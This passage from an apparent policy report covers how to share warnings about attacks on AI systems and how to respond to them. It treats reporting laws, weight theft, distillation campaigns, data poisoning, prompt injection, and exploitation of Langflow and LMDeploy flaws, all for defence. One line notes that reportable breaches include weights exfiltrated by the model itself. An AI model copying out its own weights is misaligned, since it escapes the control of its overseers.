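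That estimate assumes that each vendor's list is a random sample, but vendors have different customers in different countries, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. A vendor may also leave out indicators that it considers old or unreliable. The calculation is more useful as a reason for caution about how much the lists cover than as a measurement. A company that searches for every indicator it receives and finds nothing has learned only that those traces are absent.

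The delays may matter more for AI. Many exposed Ollama addresses disappear within days, so a month-old list of them would be mostly useless. Several of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic measured also lasted less than a month. A late warning about a malicious model can still help people find and remove it, because the file's hash stays valid for as long as someone has the file.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. Limited coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They valued intelligence that saved their analysts time, and mostly judged it informally. An AI sharing body may therefore keep its members happy with a few well-explained warnings a week while missing most attacks. The body could find out how much it was missing by comparing its warnings with attacks that members discovered by other means, and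 it could publish the typical delay.

### Why members may take more than they give

A warning mainly benefits the people who receive it, while the sender does the work. Suppose a sharing body has ten members, and each finds one attack a year that could affect the others. Preparing a report costs $5,000 and saves each of the other nine members $3,000. If everyone reports, each member saves $27,000 from the others' reports, or $22,000 after the cost of its own. But a member that only reads the others' reports saves the full $27,000. Each member is therefore $5,000 better off not reporting, whatever the others do, but none of them gets these savings if they all do the same.

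Sending a report takes staff time, but the risks to the sender are probably the larger burden. Competitors learn from the report that the sender had a weakness, and customers or journalists may see it if someone leaks it. Companies also worry about lawsuits and competition law. AI developers have a further temptation to stay silent, because one that blocks a distillation campaign may gain if the attacker moves on to a rival.

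Several things discourage free-riding. Companies that deal with each other for years can notice who never contributes. A member that only partly understands an attack may share what it knows because others might be able to explain the rest. In the C2 ISAC, the founding companies run the board and have a stake in its success. Small groups like the Forum should therefore have less free-riding than an exchange with hundreds of members, though they also have fewer sources.

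Gekker and colleagues recommend membership fees, expected contributions, or reporting duties tied to the benefits of membership. Fees fund the body but do not produce reports. A strict rule of "no contribution, no warnings" would produce reports, but many would be worthless if the body judged contributions by number alone. The rule would also exclude hospitals and small companies that have nothing to report because they cannot detect attacks, even though they are among the organisations that most need warnings.

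A better rule would base each member's duties on what it can provide. Large developers could be required to report attacks promptly and to send regular counts of suspicious events, including in quiet weeks. A hospital could be required only to reply to each warning, confirming that it had searched for the indicators and saying whether it found any. These replies would take little effort and would give the body a record of whether its warnings reached anyone in time, which most feeds lack.

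## Reporting duties and legal protection

Unlike a sharing body, which can set duties only for its members, a law can require reports from every company within its scope. As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and the United States require reports about some attacks on AI systems. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other events, such as models causing disasters or hackers shutting down a power station, and an attack on a model often fits neither description.

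The law also affects companies that share information voluntarily, because it determines whether competitors, customers or regulators can use a warning against the company that sent it.

### Who must report what

In the table, ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a response team is an EU country's national team for handling computer security incidents.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the recipient warn others? |
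|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the code binds only its signatories | A serious incident; under the code, also a serious security breach such as theft of weights | Act: without undue delay. Code: 5 days for a breach, 2 to 15 days for other incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
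| NIS2, in force through national laws | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data centre providers | A significant incident | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a fuller one, a final report a month later | National response team or authority | Yes, other affected EU states and ENISA, where appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules in force since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | Yes, response teams in other countries where the product is available |
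| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident; theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No, but it may pass reports to government |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, if they offer the model in New York | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | No, but it may pass reports to government |
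| US CIRCIA rule, not yet in force | As proposed, about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Yes, if a report about a continuing threat contains indicators it can share anonymously |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a model's weights may not have harmed anyone yet, so the definition does not clearly cover it.

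The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap. Its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which explicitly includes exfiltration of the weights, even by the model itself. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that has not signed could argue that it need not report a theft until somebody gets hurt.

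NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, lists cloud computing as a sector but not AI development. A developer that hosts models for business customers may still count as a cloud provider. For cloud providers, a 2024 regulation treats an incident as significant if it could lead to the exfiltration of trade secrets. NIS2 does not mention model weights, but secret weights would usually qualify as trade secrets, so the directive may set the shortest deadline for reporting their theft.

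The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, which include a chatbot that people install on a laptop but generally not an online service used only through a browser. Theft from the developer's servers may therefore fall outside this law unless the thief also reached something that could compromise the installed product.

California's SB 53 treats unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, uses the same words.

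New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it as covering theft, unauthorised access and inadvertent release of the weights, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law.

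The RAISE Act is still stricter about time. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal decision. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations. Both state laws could face a federal challenge, since President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

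The rule under CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would be the broadest reporting rule in the United States. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule would probably cover the large AI developers because information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, although AI is not. Until the rule takes effect, developers can report to CISA voluntarily.

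### The clocks after a theft of weights

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco sells access to a frontier model in Europe and has signed the code of practice. It hosts models for European companies, so NIS2 covers it as a cloud provider. It also sells a desktop app in Europe and offers the model in New York.

- **Wednesday 2 December 2026, 09:00.** An alert reports a large transfer from the model store. It may be a backup, so no clock starts yet.
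- **Wednesday 2 December, 15:00.** Investigators confirm that someone has copied the weights. The NIS2 clock starts, with a first notice due at 15:00 on Thursday and a fuller one at 15:00 on Saturday. The code's clock starts too, and that report is due by Monday 7 December.
- **Friday 4 December, 10:00.** Investigators discover that the thief also entered the system that builds the desktop app, and could have added malicious code. This starts the Cyber Resilience Act's clock. The first notice is due at 10:00 on Saturday and the second at 10:00 on Monday.
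- **Wednesday 20 January 2027, 12:00.** The developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital, and that a patient was injured as a result. New York's report is due by noon on Saturday 23 January and California's by 4 February.

Neither state is entitled to an incident report during the first seven weeks. Even in January, the developer's lawyers might argue that the injury resulted from the attack on the hospital rather than from the theft.

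Other duties may also apply. If the thief also took personal data, EU data protection law generally allows 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours to notify their department, and that publicly traded companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. That filing is due within four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors.

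All these deadlines come too late to stop the copying. If the transfer of a one-terabyte model began at 09:00 and ran at one gigabit per second, it would have finished by about 11:15, nearly four hours before the first legal reporting period began. A prompt report could still help other companies if the thief planned to use the same method on them.

### Why a report is not yet a warning

Other developers may hear nothing about a reported incident. California's reporting form collects the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official can use these facts to decide whether to investigate. An engineer at another developer would need the network addresses, the privileges of any stolen token and the sign that first revealed the theft.

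The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not require this, and the office must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not provide a way to share reports with other developers. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so the theft in the example might first appear in the January 2028 figures. New York's first annual report, also due in January 2028, goes to the governor and legislative leaders.

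EU law does more to pass the information on. The 24-hour "early warning" under NIS2 goes to an authority rather than to other potential victims, but the authority can then alert other countries and, if necessary, the public. NIS2 also requires companies to inform customers, where appropriate, if an incident is likely to disrupt their service. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must tell affected users about the problem and any steps they can take. In the example, users of the desktop app therefore have the clearest legal right to a warning, while rival developers that rely on the same storage software have no such right.

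CISA would have to review CIRCIA reports about continuing threats immediately and pass on usable, anonymized indicators. It has already improved its voluntary reporting form. The version of 9 November uses terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. This should work well for a stolen password but probably less well for a poisoned dataset, which ATT&CK was not designed to describe.

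### Attacks that fall outside the definitions

A near miss usually triggers no reporting duty. If the developer had cancelled the token before the transfer began, it would have had little to report under the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act provide for voluntary reports of near misses, but they also require reports of incidents that could have caused serious damage, even if they did not. A company may therefore still have to report a failed theft if the intruder got far enough. It has to decide within a day, often with incomplete logs.

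Data poisoning is even harder to classify. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 malicious web pages and a developer's crawler collects them. Nobody has broken into the developer's network, and the developer chose to copy the pages. If its staff find the poison before training, there is no harm and arguably no incident. If they find it after release, the state laws would still require an injury or another listed danger. The case is easier to classify if an intruder alters files in the developer's own data store, because that is a conventional breach of integrity and could be significant under NIS2.

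Distillation fits the definitions worst because it leaves the weights in place. A developer could argue under NIS2 that extracted hidden reasoning is a trade secret. That argument is weaker for ordinary answers, which the developer sells to anyone with an account. The 2026 campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges, but SB 53's definition would not have required Anthropic to report any of these campaigns. Warnings about distillation therefore depend almost entirely on voluntary sharing.

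The two state laws also leave out organisations that only use AI. DWT notes that a company that builds on someone else's model through an API is not a frontier developer. A hospital whose agent leaks patient records after a prompt injection would have duties under health and privacy law, and in the EU probably under NIS2, but those duties depend on the leaked records and the disruption. The hospital might never mention the hidden instruction, which other users of the same agent need to know about.

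### The US law that protects voluntary sharing

In the United States, the main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the Act's main protections: it limits liability for monitoring a company's own systems and for sharing threat information, exempts that information from freedom of information laws, and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege. The Act also restricts how federal agencies may use the information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state law, which reassures companies that worry about lawsuits in several states.

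The Act covers some AI threats more clearly than others. The network address of a server that received stolen weights is a typical indicator. Distillation campaigns are less clearly covered, because the Act excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Developers could argue that stolen cards, false identities and attempts to decrypt hidden reasoning go well beyond breach of contract. The Act also covers methods of defeating a security control, which could include jailbreaks, but a court might not treat a model's refusal to discuss weapons as a security control. Companies must also remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat, which takes time when the evidence consists of thousands of prompts.

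Congress has let the protection lapse twice. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for a few days before Congress retroactively extended it to 30 September. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That was still the expiry date on 23 November, when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office wanted a long renewal.

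A longer renewal has wide support but no clear route through the Senate. The House included an extension through 2035 in its annual defence bill, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations want the final bill to keep it. The House text would also add a definition of AI, which might settle some doubts about what counts as an indicator. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July, for reasons unrelated to information sharing. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, as another obstacle because he wants any renewal to address his free speech concerns.

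The effect of a lapse is hard to judge. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be fundamentally at risk without the Act. Yet Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have limited effect on sharing. That lapse was short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection. Information they had already shared also stayed protected under the Act. A permanent expiry might reduce sharing more, particularly among companies deciding whether to share for the first time.

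### Competition law and confidentiality

AI developers that share information are often direct competitors, so they have to consider antitrust law. The 2015 Act lets private companies exchange threat indicators and help each other with defence without breaking federal antitrust law. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

Those limits affect how developers can respond to distillation. One developer might give another the network addresses and payment card fingerprints of 300 fraudulent accounts, which look like threat indicators. If it also sent the names and spending of every customer in the same region, the file would look much more like a customer list. An agreement among all the developers to refuse service to a particular company could resemble a boycott, even if the company had behaved badly. It would be safer for each developer to receive the evidence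 and decide for itself.

The antitrust risk would not become extreme if the Act expired. In 2014, before Congress passed it, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their policy statement is weaker than an exemption, however, because it does not prevent private lawsuits. European competition law has no equivalent exemption. NIS2 encourages companies to set up sharing arrangements, but companies must still keep prices and business plans out of what they share.

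Confidentiality rules also have gaps. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the 2015 Act protects indicators that companies give to the government. Neither law stops a rival's employee from forwarding a warning to a journalist. Companies rely on contracts and sharing labels to prevent such leaks, but a leak may do damage long before a court can enforce a contract.

### ANCHOR-CI and frank discussion

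The 2015 Act works best for sharing specific technical facts. Officials and companies also need to discuss matters that are not indicators, such as why a control failed or which weakness a company cannot afford to fix. For almost 20 years they could do so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was exempt from a federal law that generally requires advisory committees to meet in public. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025.

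The department introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former homeland security official Matt Hayden says ANCHOR-CI lets CISA quickly convene meetings about emerging threats. CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors, which could bring in an AI developer without creating a new AI sector. Hayden expects that a new sector would cause a fight between departments over who should lead it. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on the old arrangements.

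Closing a meeting to reporters does not stop a customer from suing over something a company admitted there. If a developer told the council that it had known for six months that its agents could leak passwords, the 2015 Act might protect the technical description of the flaw but not the admission of delay. The department cannot grant general immunity from private lawsuits, so Congress would have to. Without that immunity, company lawyers have good reason to send someone who will listen and say little.

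On 12 November, the White House task force discussed a similar problem, namely how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, describes this as a discussion of possible approaches, not a new legal protection.

### Should reports be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that it addresses the free-riding that weakens voluntary sharing, because companies can no longer choose to stay silent while their competitors report. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CIRCIA should allow CISA to send help to victims, compare attacks across sectors and tell other defenders how to protect themselves. Three developers might each regard a stolen supplier password as an isolated event, but an agency with all three reports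 could see that the supplier was the common factor.

Critics reply that the agency may not be able to find those three reports. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises comments on the CIRCIA proposal, which warned that its broad definition would flood CISA with minor incidents. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) attributes to CISA an estimate of 316,000 organisations. If one in ten filed a single report each year, CISA would receive about 31,600, or 87 a day. At two hours per report, that would occupy about 35 full-time analysts. If one report in 200 concerned an attack on AI, someone would have to recognise about three such reports a week.

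The companies that commented also objected to overlapping duties and to handing over sensitive details about their weaknesses. Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to reduce the overlap by letting each state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule is meant to address catastrophic risk. CIRCIA was written for cyber incidents in general, so it may not qualify.

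The argument about candour is harder to settle. An engineer may tell a trusted colleague, "We think they got in through the backup system, but we're not sure." Lawyers may remove that guess from a legal filing, even though it could be what another company needs. Mandatory reporting can also discourage investigation, since most deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a developer that keeps poor logs becomes aware of less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

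Legislators can reduce the fear of reporting while keeping reports mandatory. Under NIS2, notification does not in itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA bars lawsuits based solely on submitting a required report and limits how regulators can use the report's contents. These provisions do not protect the underlying conduct, so a company that neglected its security can still be sued over the neglect.

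The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for confirmed theft of frontier weights. Such thefts should be rare enough that reports would not overwhelm anyone, they are fairly easy to define, and victims have strong commercial reasons to hide them. Yet the American state laws require a report only if the theft causes injury. Mandatory reporting is a poor fit for blocked prompt injections, because they are too common and most reveal nothing new. A protected voluntary channel, such as the one proposed under SAFE, would probably collect better information about them. In either case, the recipient also needs a duty and a deadline to pass on what others can use, which neither California nor New York has imposed.

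## Acting on a warning in time

An organisation that receives a warning has to find out whether it is exposed, choose a countermeasure and carry it out before it is attacked. When the warning concerns a newly published flaw in AI software, it may have less than a day, but most organisations take much longer to install an update.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Langflow is a free tool for building AI agents by arranging components on a screen. On 17 March 2026, a public advisory explained that anyone who could reach a Langflow server could make it run their own code, with one request and no password. The security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours, and its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the attacks on them. The first came just under 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers probably built theirs from the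 advisory. Less than five hours later, one attacker copied a server's settings, which on a real Langflow server usually include database passwords and keys for cloud services.

Attackers moved faster in the second case. LMDeploy, which runs models that can interpret images, let users supply an image's web address without checking whether it pointed inside the owner's network. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack on a decoy server came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. Over eight minutes, the attacker tried to get the server's cloud credentials and looked for databases on the network behind it.

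These are the first attacks on Sysdig's decoys, so someone may have attacked a real server earlier. Sysdig also sells software that detects such attacks, so it has more reason to write about flaws that attackers use within hours than about flaws they ignore. The two cases show how short the interval can be, but they are weak evidence of the average.

CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). It added an earlier Langflow flaw in May 2025. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM and Starlette, a web framework built into many Python programs, among the September additions. NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog* shows that CISA added MONAI Label, which helps medical researchers label scans for training AI, in late November.

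A KEV entry is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it can come too late to be the first warning. Attackers were already using the March Langflow flaw and the LMDeploy flaw when Sysdig published its accounts, but neither flaw was in the catalogue at that point.

Patching takes far longer than these attacks did. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual study of data breaches fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, using data that Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed to the study. The nine-day figure is probably for individual machines, while the 43 days run until an organisation has fixed every affected machine. Abbasi also found that 35% of affected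 instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw.

None of these figures is specific to AI software, but even nine days is about 11 times as long as the Langflow attackers needed. The first response therefore usually has to be quicker than a patch, such as blocking access to the server from the internet. That may also protect against flaws nobody has found yet. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reports that by 1 September attackers were using another Langflow flaw that required no password. A company that had put its server behind a separate login in March would probably have been safe from both flaws.

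### A warning that arrives too late

Suppose a company runs a Langflow server and relies on an information-sharing body for warnings. Sysdig recorded the attack times below, and the rest of the example is invented. The advisory appears at 20:05 UTC on Tuesday 17 March.

| Step | Time taken | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sharing body notices the advisory | 2 hours | Tuesday 22:05 |
| Checking: an analyst confirms the flaw and the affected versions | 4 hours | Wednesday 02:05 |
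| Sending: a manager approves the warning and it goes out | 2 hours | Wednesday 04:05 |
| Reading: the email waits in a shared mailbox | 9 hours | Wednesday 13:05 |
| Acting: staff look for the server (5 hours), get permission to restrict it (4 hours) and change the firewall (1 hour) | 10 hours | Wednesday 23:05 |

The whole process takes 27 hours. The first attack comes at 16:04 on Wednesday, and an attacker copies the passwords and keys at 20:55, more than two hours before the firewall change.

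Checking the flaw twice as fast would save two hours, but the analyst would be more likely to make a mistake, and the company would still finish at 21:05, ten minutes after the theft. The larger delays are at the company itself. If the warning went to the phone of someone on duty, who read it within 15 minutes, the company would finish at 14:20, before the first attack. An up-to-date list of servers and permission agreed in advance would together save up to nine hours. With all three changes, the company would finish at 05:20, nine hours and 15 minutes after the advisory, which would also have been fast enough in the LMDeploy case.

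Detection can matter more than it does in this example. LMDeploy's developers published a notice in their repository on 18 April, three days before the flaw reached GitHub's main page. Anyone who saw the notice then had more than 84 hours before the first recorded attack, so even the slow 27-hour process would have finished in time. Such notices are hard to search for, so a company has to follow each product's repository separately. That is practical for the five or ten AI tools exposed to the internet, but probably not for every program the company uses.

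### Matching the action to the threat

The times in this table are rough estimates for a prepared organisation. None of the actions recovers data that an attacker has already copied.

| Action | Threat | Speed | Cost in service | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Stolen token or key | Minutes | Jobs that use the credential stop | Yes, by issuing a new one |
| Block linked accounts | Distillation | Minutes to block, days to find them all | Some honest customers lose access | Mostly, though some customers may not return |
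| Limit outgoing data | Theft of weights or secrets | Minutes to hours | Large transfers slow down or fail | Yes |
| Remove a package or model | Malicious file, or a flaw with no patch | Minutes, or weeks if it needs a replacement | Features that depend on it stop | Yes, if the owner keeps an isolated copy |
| Restrict an agent's tools | Prompt injection | Minutes | Staff do the blocked steps by hand | Yes |
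| Return to an earlier model | Poisoned or altered model | Hours, if a tested copy exists | Users lose recent improvements | Yes |
| Retrain | Poisoned model with no clean earlier version | Weeks to months | The model stays offline or restricted, and training costs money again | No, the money is spent |

The order of response steps matters when an attacker may still be inside a system. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* advises owners to replace all of Langflow's keys after isolating the server, whether or not they have patched it. If they replaced the keys first, an intruder who could still read the server's settings would collect the new ones.

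Limits on outgoing data work best on servers that do a narrow task. Sysdig recommends that model servers connect only to model storage and the logging system. On an LMDeploy server, that rule would also break the legitimate feature for fetching web images, so the owner would have to ask users to upload images directly. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker who gets stolen data back in an ordinary reply, as the program that InferD caught was designed to do.

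Removing a vulnerable component can leave a system without a function it needs. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) describes a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an old library that protects websites against forged form submissions. Its developers stopped updating it many years ago, so a patch is unlikely. Mandiant, the security company that helped disclose the flaw, told users to replace the library with a supported one. A site owner who only deleted it would stop the new attack but lose the protection against forged forms. Organizations that use an abandoned AI package or a backdoored public model also have to choose between deleting it and replacing it, and finding a substitute model that performs as well may take weeks of testing.

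Restricting an agent is often the least disruptive response because the agent can keep doing part of its job. An agent that processes invoices could still read them and fill in the accounts while staff send its outgoing emails. Under the cost-loss rule, this small inconvenience is worthwhile even when an attack is fairly unlikely.

Returning to an earlier model helps only if that version predates the attack. If poisoned documents entered the training data in February, a model trained in April is no safer than one trained in June. The earlier model may also be vulnerable to jailbreaks that developers have since fixed. Retraining on the same data would reproduce any backdoor, so the developer first has to find and remove the poisoned documents or discard the whole source they came from.

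### The first three days

The most detailed public timetable for a response comes from the guidance to BOD 26-04, a directive that CISA issued to US civilian agencies in June 2026. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended steps, counted from when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue:

- **Within 2 hours:** decide whether the flaw falls in the most urgent category. If so, call in the response team and set up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on systems the attacker may control.
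- **2 to 24 hours:** save evidence that would vanish when a computer is switched off, then apply critical patches.
- **6 to 24 hours:** start containing the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker too early.
- **24 to 48 hours:** look for unauthorised access, stolen data and ways the attacker could return.
- **48 to 72 hours:** write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps.

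The team checks for a break-in as well as patching, because a KEV listing means attacks have already begun. If the team patches a server on the second day, attackers may already have stolen its passwords. CISA encourages organisations outside the government to adopt similar practices. But a developer whose model weights are being stolen cannot wait six hours to contain the theft, and should put stopping the transfer ahead of preserving evidence. Legal reporting deadlines may be running at the same time, so someone other than the engineers should handle them.

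According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), when a company asks for help, the agency analyses its report and can then notify other victims, share ways of detecting the attack, help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure or offer direct assistance. It can do several of these at once. The playbook's fact sheet gives no time limits for any of them, so a company should cancel its stolen keys without waiting for CISA to reply.

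The playbook's checklist covers what the company has already done to fix the problem, including whether it has rolled back a model, and which external systems the model could access directly. An operator that recorded these connections beforehand can list the systems in minutes and warn their owners. Otherwise, its staff may have to reconstruct the connections from logs during the attack.

### Alert levels and authority agreed in advance

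Treating every warning as an emergency would exhaust staff. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for fixing a flaw based on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. According to Tenable, a security company, agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check those systems for a break-in, while the least dangerous can wait for the next major upgrade. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell in the three-day category and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Paubox.

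That leaves far more time for the few urgent cases. But three days is still longer than the Langflow and LMDeploy attackers needed, so a company with an exposed server should restrict access on the first day and use the remaining time to patch.

The directive grades flaws, whereas an AI company also needs levels for threats such as weight theft and prompt injection. They could look like this:

| Level | What triggers it | What staff do | Who can order it |
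|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Attacks on similar companies | Keep logs longer and review new access to the model store | Any analyst |
| Guard | The company uses the affected software, or has blocked an attempt | Restrict internet access and hold agents' messages to new recipients | Analyst on duty |
| Contain | Signs of an intruder | Cancel tokens, cap outgoing data and suspend affected agents | Analyst on duty, who then tells a manager |
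| Shut down | Someone appears to be copying the weights | Disconnect the model store, even if service stops | Engineer and manager, or the engineer alone if the manager doesn't answer in five minutes |

An engineer who might be punished for stopping a profitable service will look for a manager before acting. That delay matters because a thief can copy a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes on a fast connection. Managers should therefore put in writing that staff who follow the rules won't be blamed for a false alarm.

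Each level also needs an end date. If "guard" expired after 72 hours unless someone renewed it, staff would have to look at the evidence again. Without an end date, the restrictions could stay in place for months, until staff started finding ways around them.

### Knowing whether a warning applies

For every numbered flaw, CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions in its directive. The recipient has to use its own records to answer the remaining question, which is whether outsiders can reach the system. The directive requires agencies to continuously identify and label everything they own that outsiders can reach.

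Sysdig notes that data science teams often install AI tools outside the usual security review, so the security team may not know the tools exist. For example, a hospital's researchers might run MONAI Label on a computer under a desk, and the person who receives CISA's warning may never have heard of the program.

Programs often contain other software that a list of installed programs can miss. For example, a search for "Starlette" might find nothing on a server that runs several AI tools built with it. A more useful inventory would include each tool's components and their versions, the keys it holds, whether it is reachable from the internet, and the name and phone number of someone who can switch it off. For each model, the inventory should also record its source and the products that use it.

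### Practising the response

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, well above information sharing. There is little published evidence on how well people carry out such plans for AI. CISA ran its two exercises with companies in 2024, but the fact sheet for the resulting playbook does not report how long participants took to make decisions or which steps went wrong.

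A company can measure how quickly it acts on warnings by running a drill. It could send a realistic practice warning about LiteLLM on a Friday evening and record when someone reads it, when someone identifies the affected servers, and when someone with the necessary authority decides what to do. If finding the servers took five hours, the company would know to pay for a software inventory before buying another source of warnings.

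Some steps need a technical test as well as a discussion. Staff could cancel a real but unimportant token to see which jobs fail, or load last year's model and check that current software still works with it. Some exercises should end with staff learning that the warning was false, so that they also practise lifting restrictions and apologising to customers.

### Letting software respond

Software can act in seconds, which matters when attackers also automate their work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI has warned about criminals using an automated attack tool who, in some cases, took less than three hours to go from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access. Abbasi argues that staff can no longer keep up and that organisations need to repair confirmed flaws automatically. His company sells such a service, and his article has no data on how often automatic repairs break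 something or act on a false alarm.

At ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, so an analyst who took 15 minutes to log in would be too late. Software could instead check traffic leaving the model store once a minute and cut the connection if the traffic looked like theft. If it reacted within a minute, it would limit the loss to about 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of the file.

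If each check had a false positive rate of 0.01%, the 1,440 checks a day would cause about one false alarm a week. At 20 minutes each, false alarms would interrupt the connection for about 17 hours a year. A developer might accept that to protect a frontier model, particularly if servers that had already loaded the model could keep answering customers. But if a company applied the same rule to 200 agents that serve customers, it would wrongly stop an agent about 29 times a day.

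An attacker may also set off the response on purpose. If software suspends any account after 50 failed logins, someone can lock a rival out by entering the wrong password 50 times. If software shuts down any agent that reads a hidden instruction in an invoice, someone could stop a company's payments at the end of the month by sending a few fake invoices. Attackers look for ways to interrupt AI services. The visitor to Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy tested a command that by default required no password and could disconnect one of the model's servers from another.

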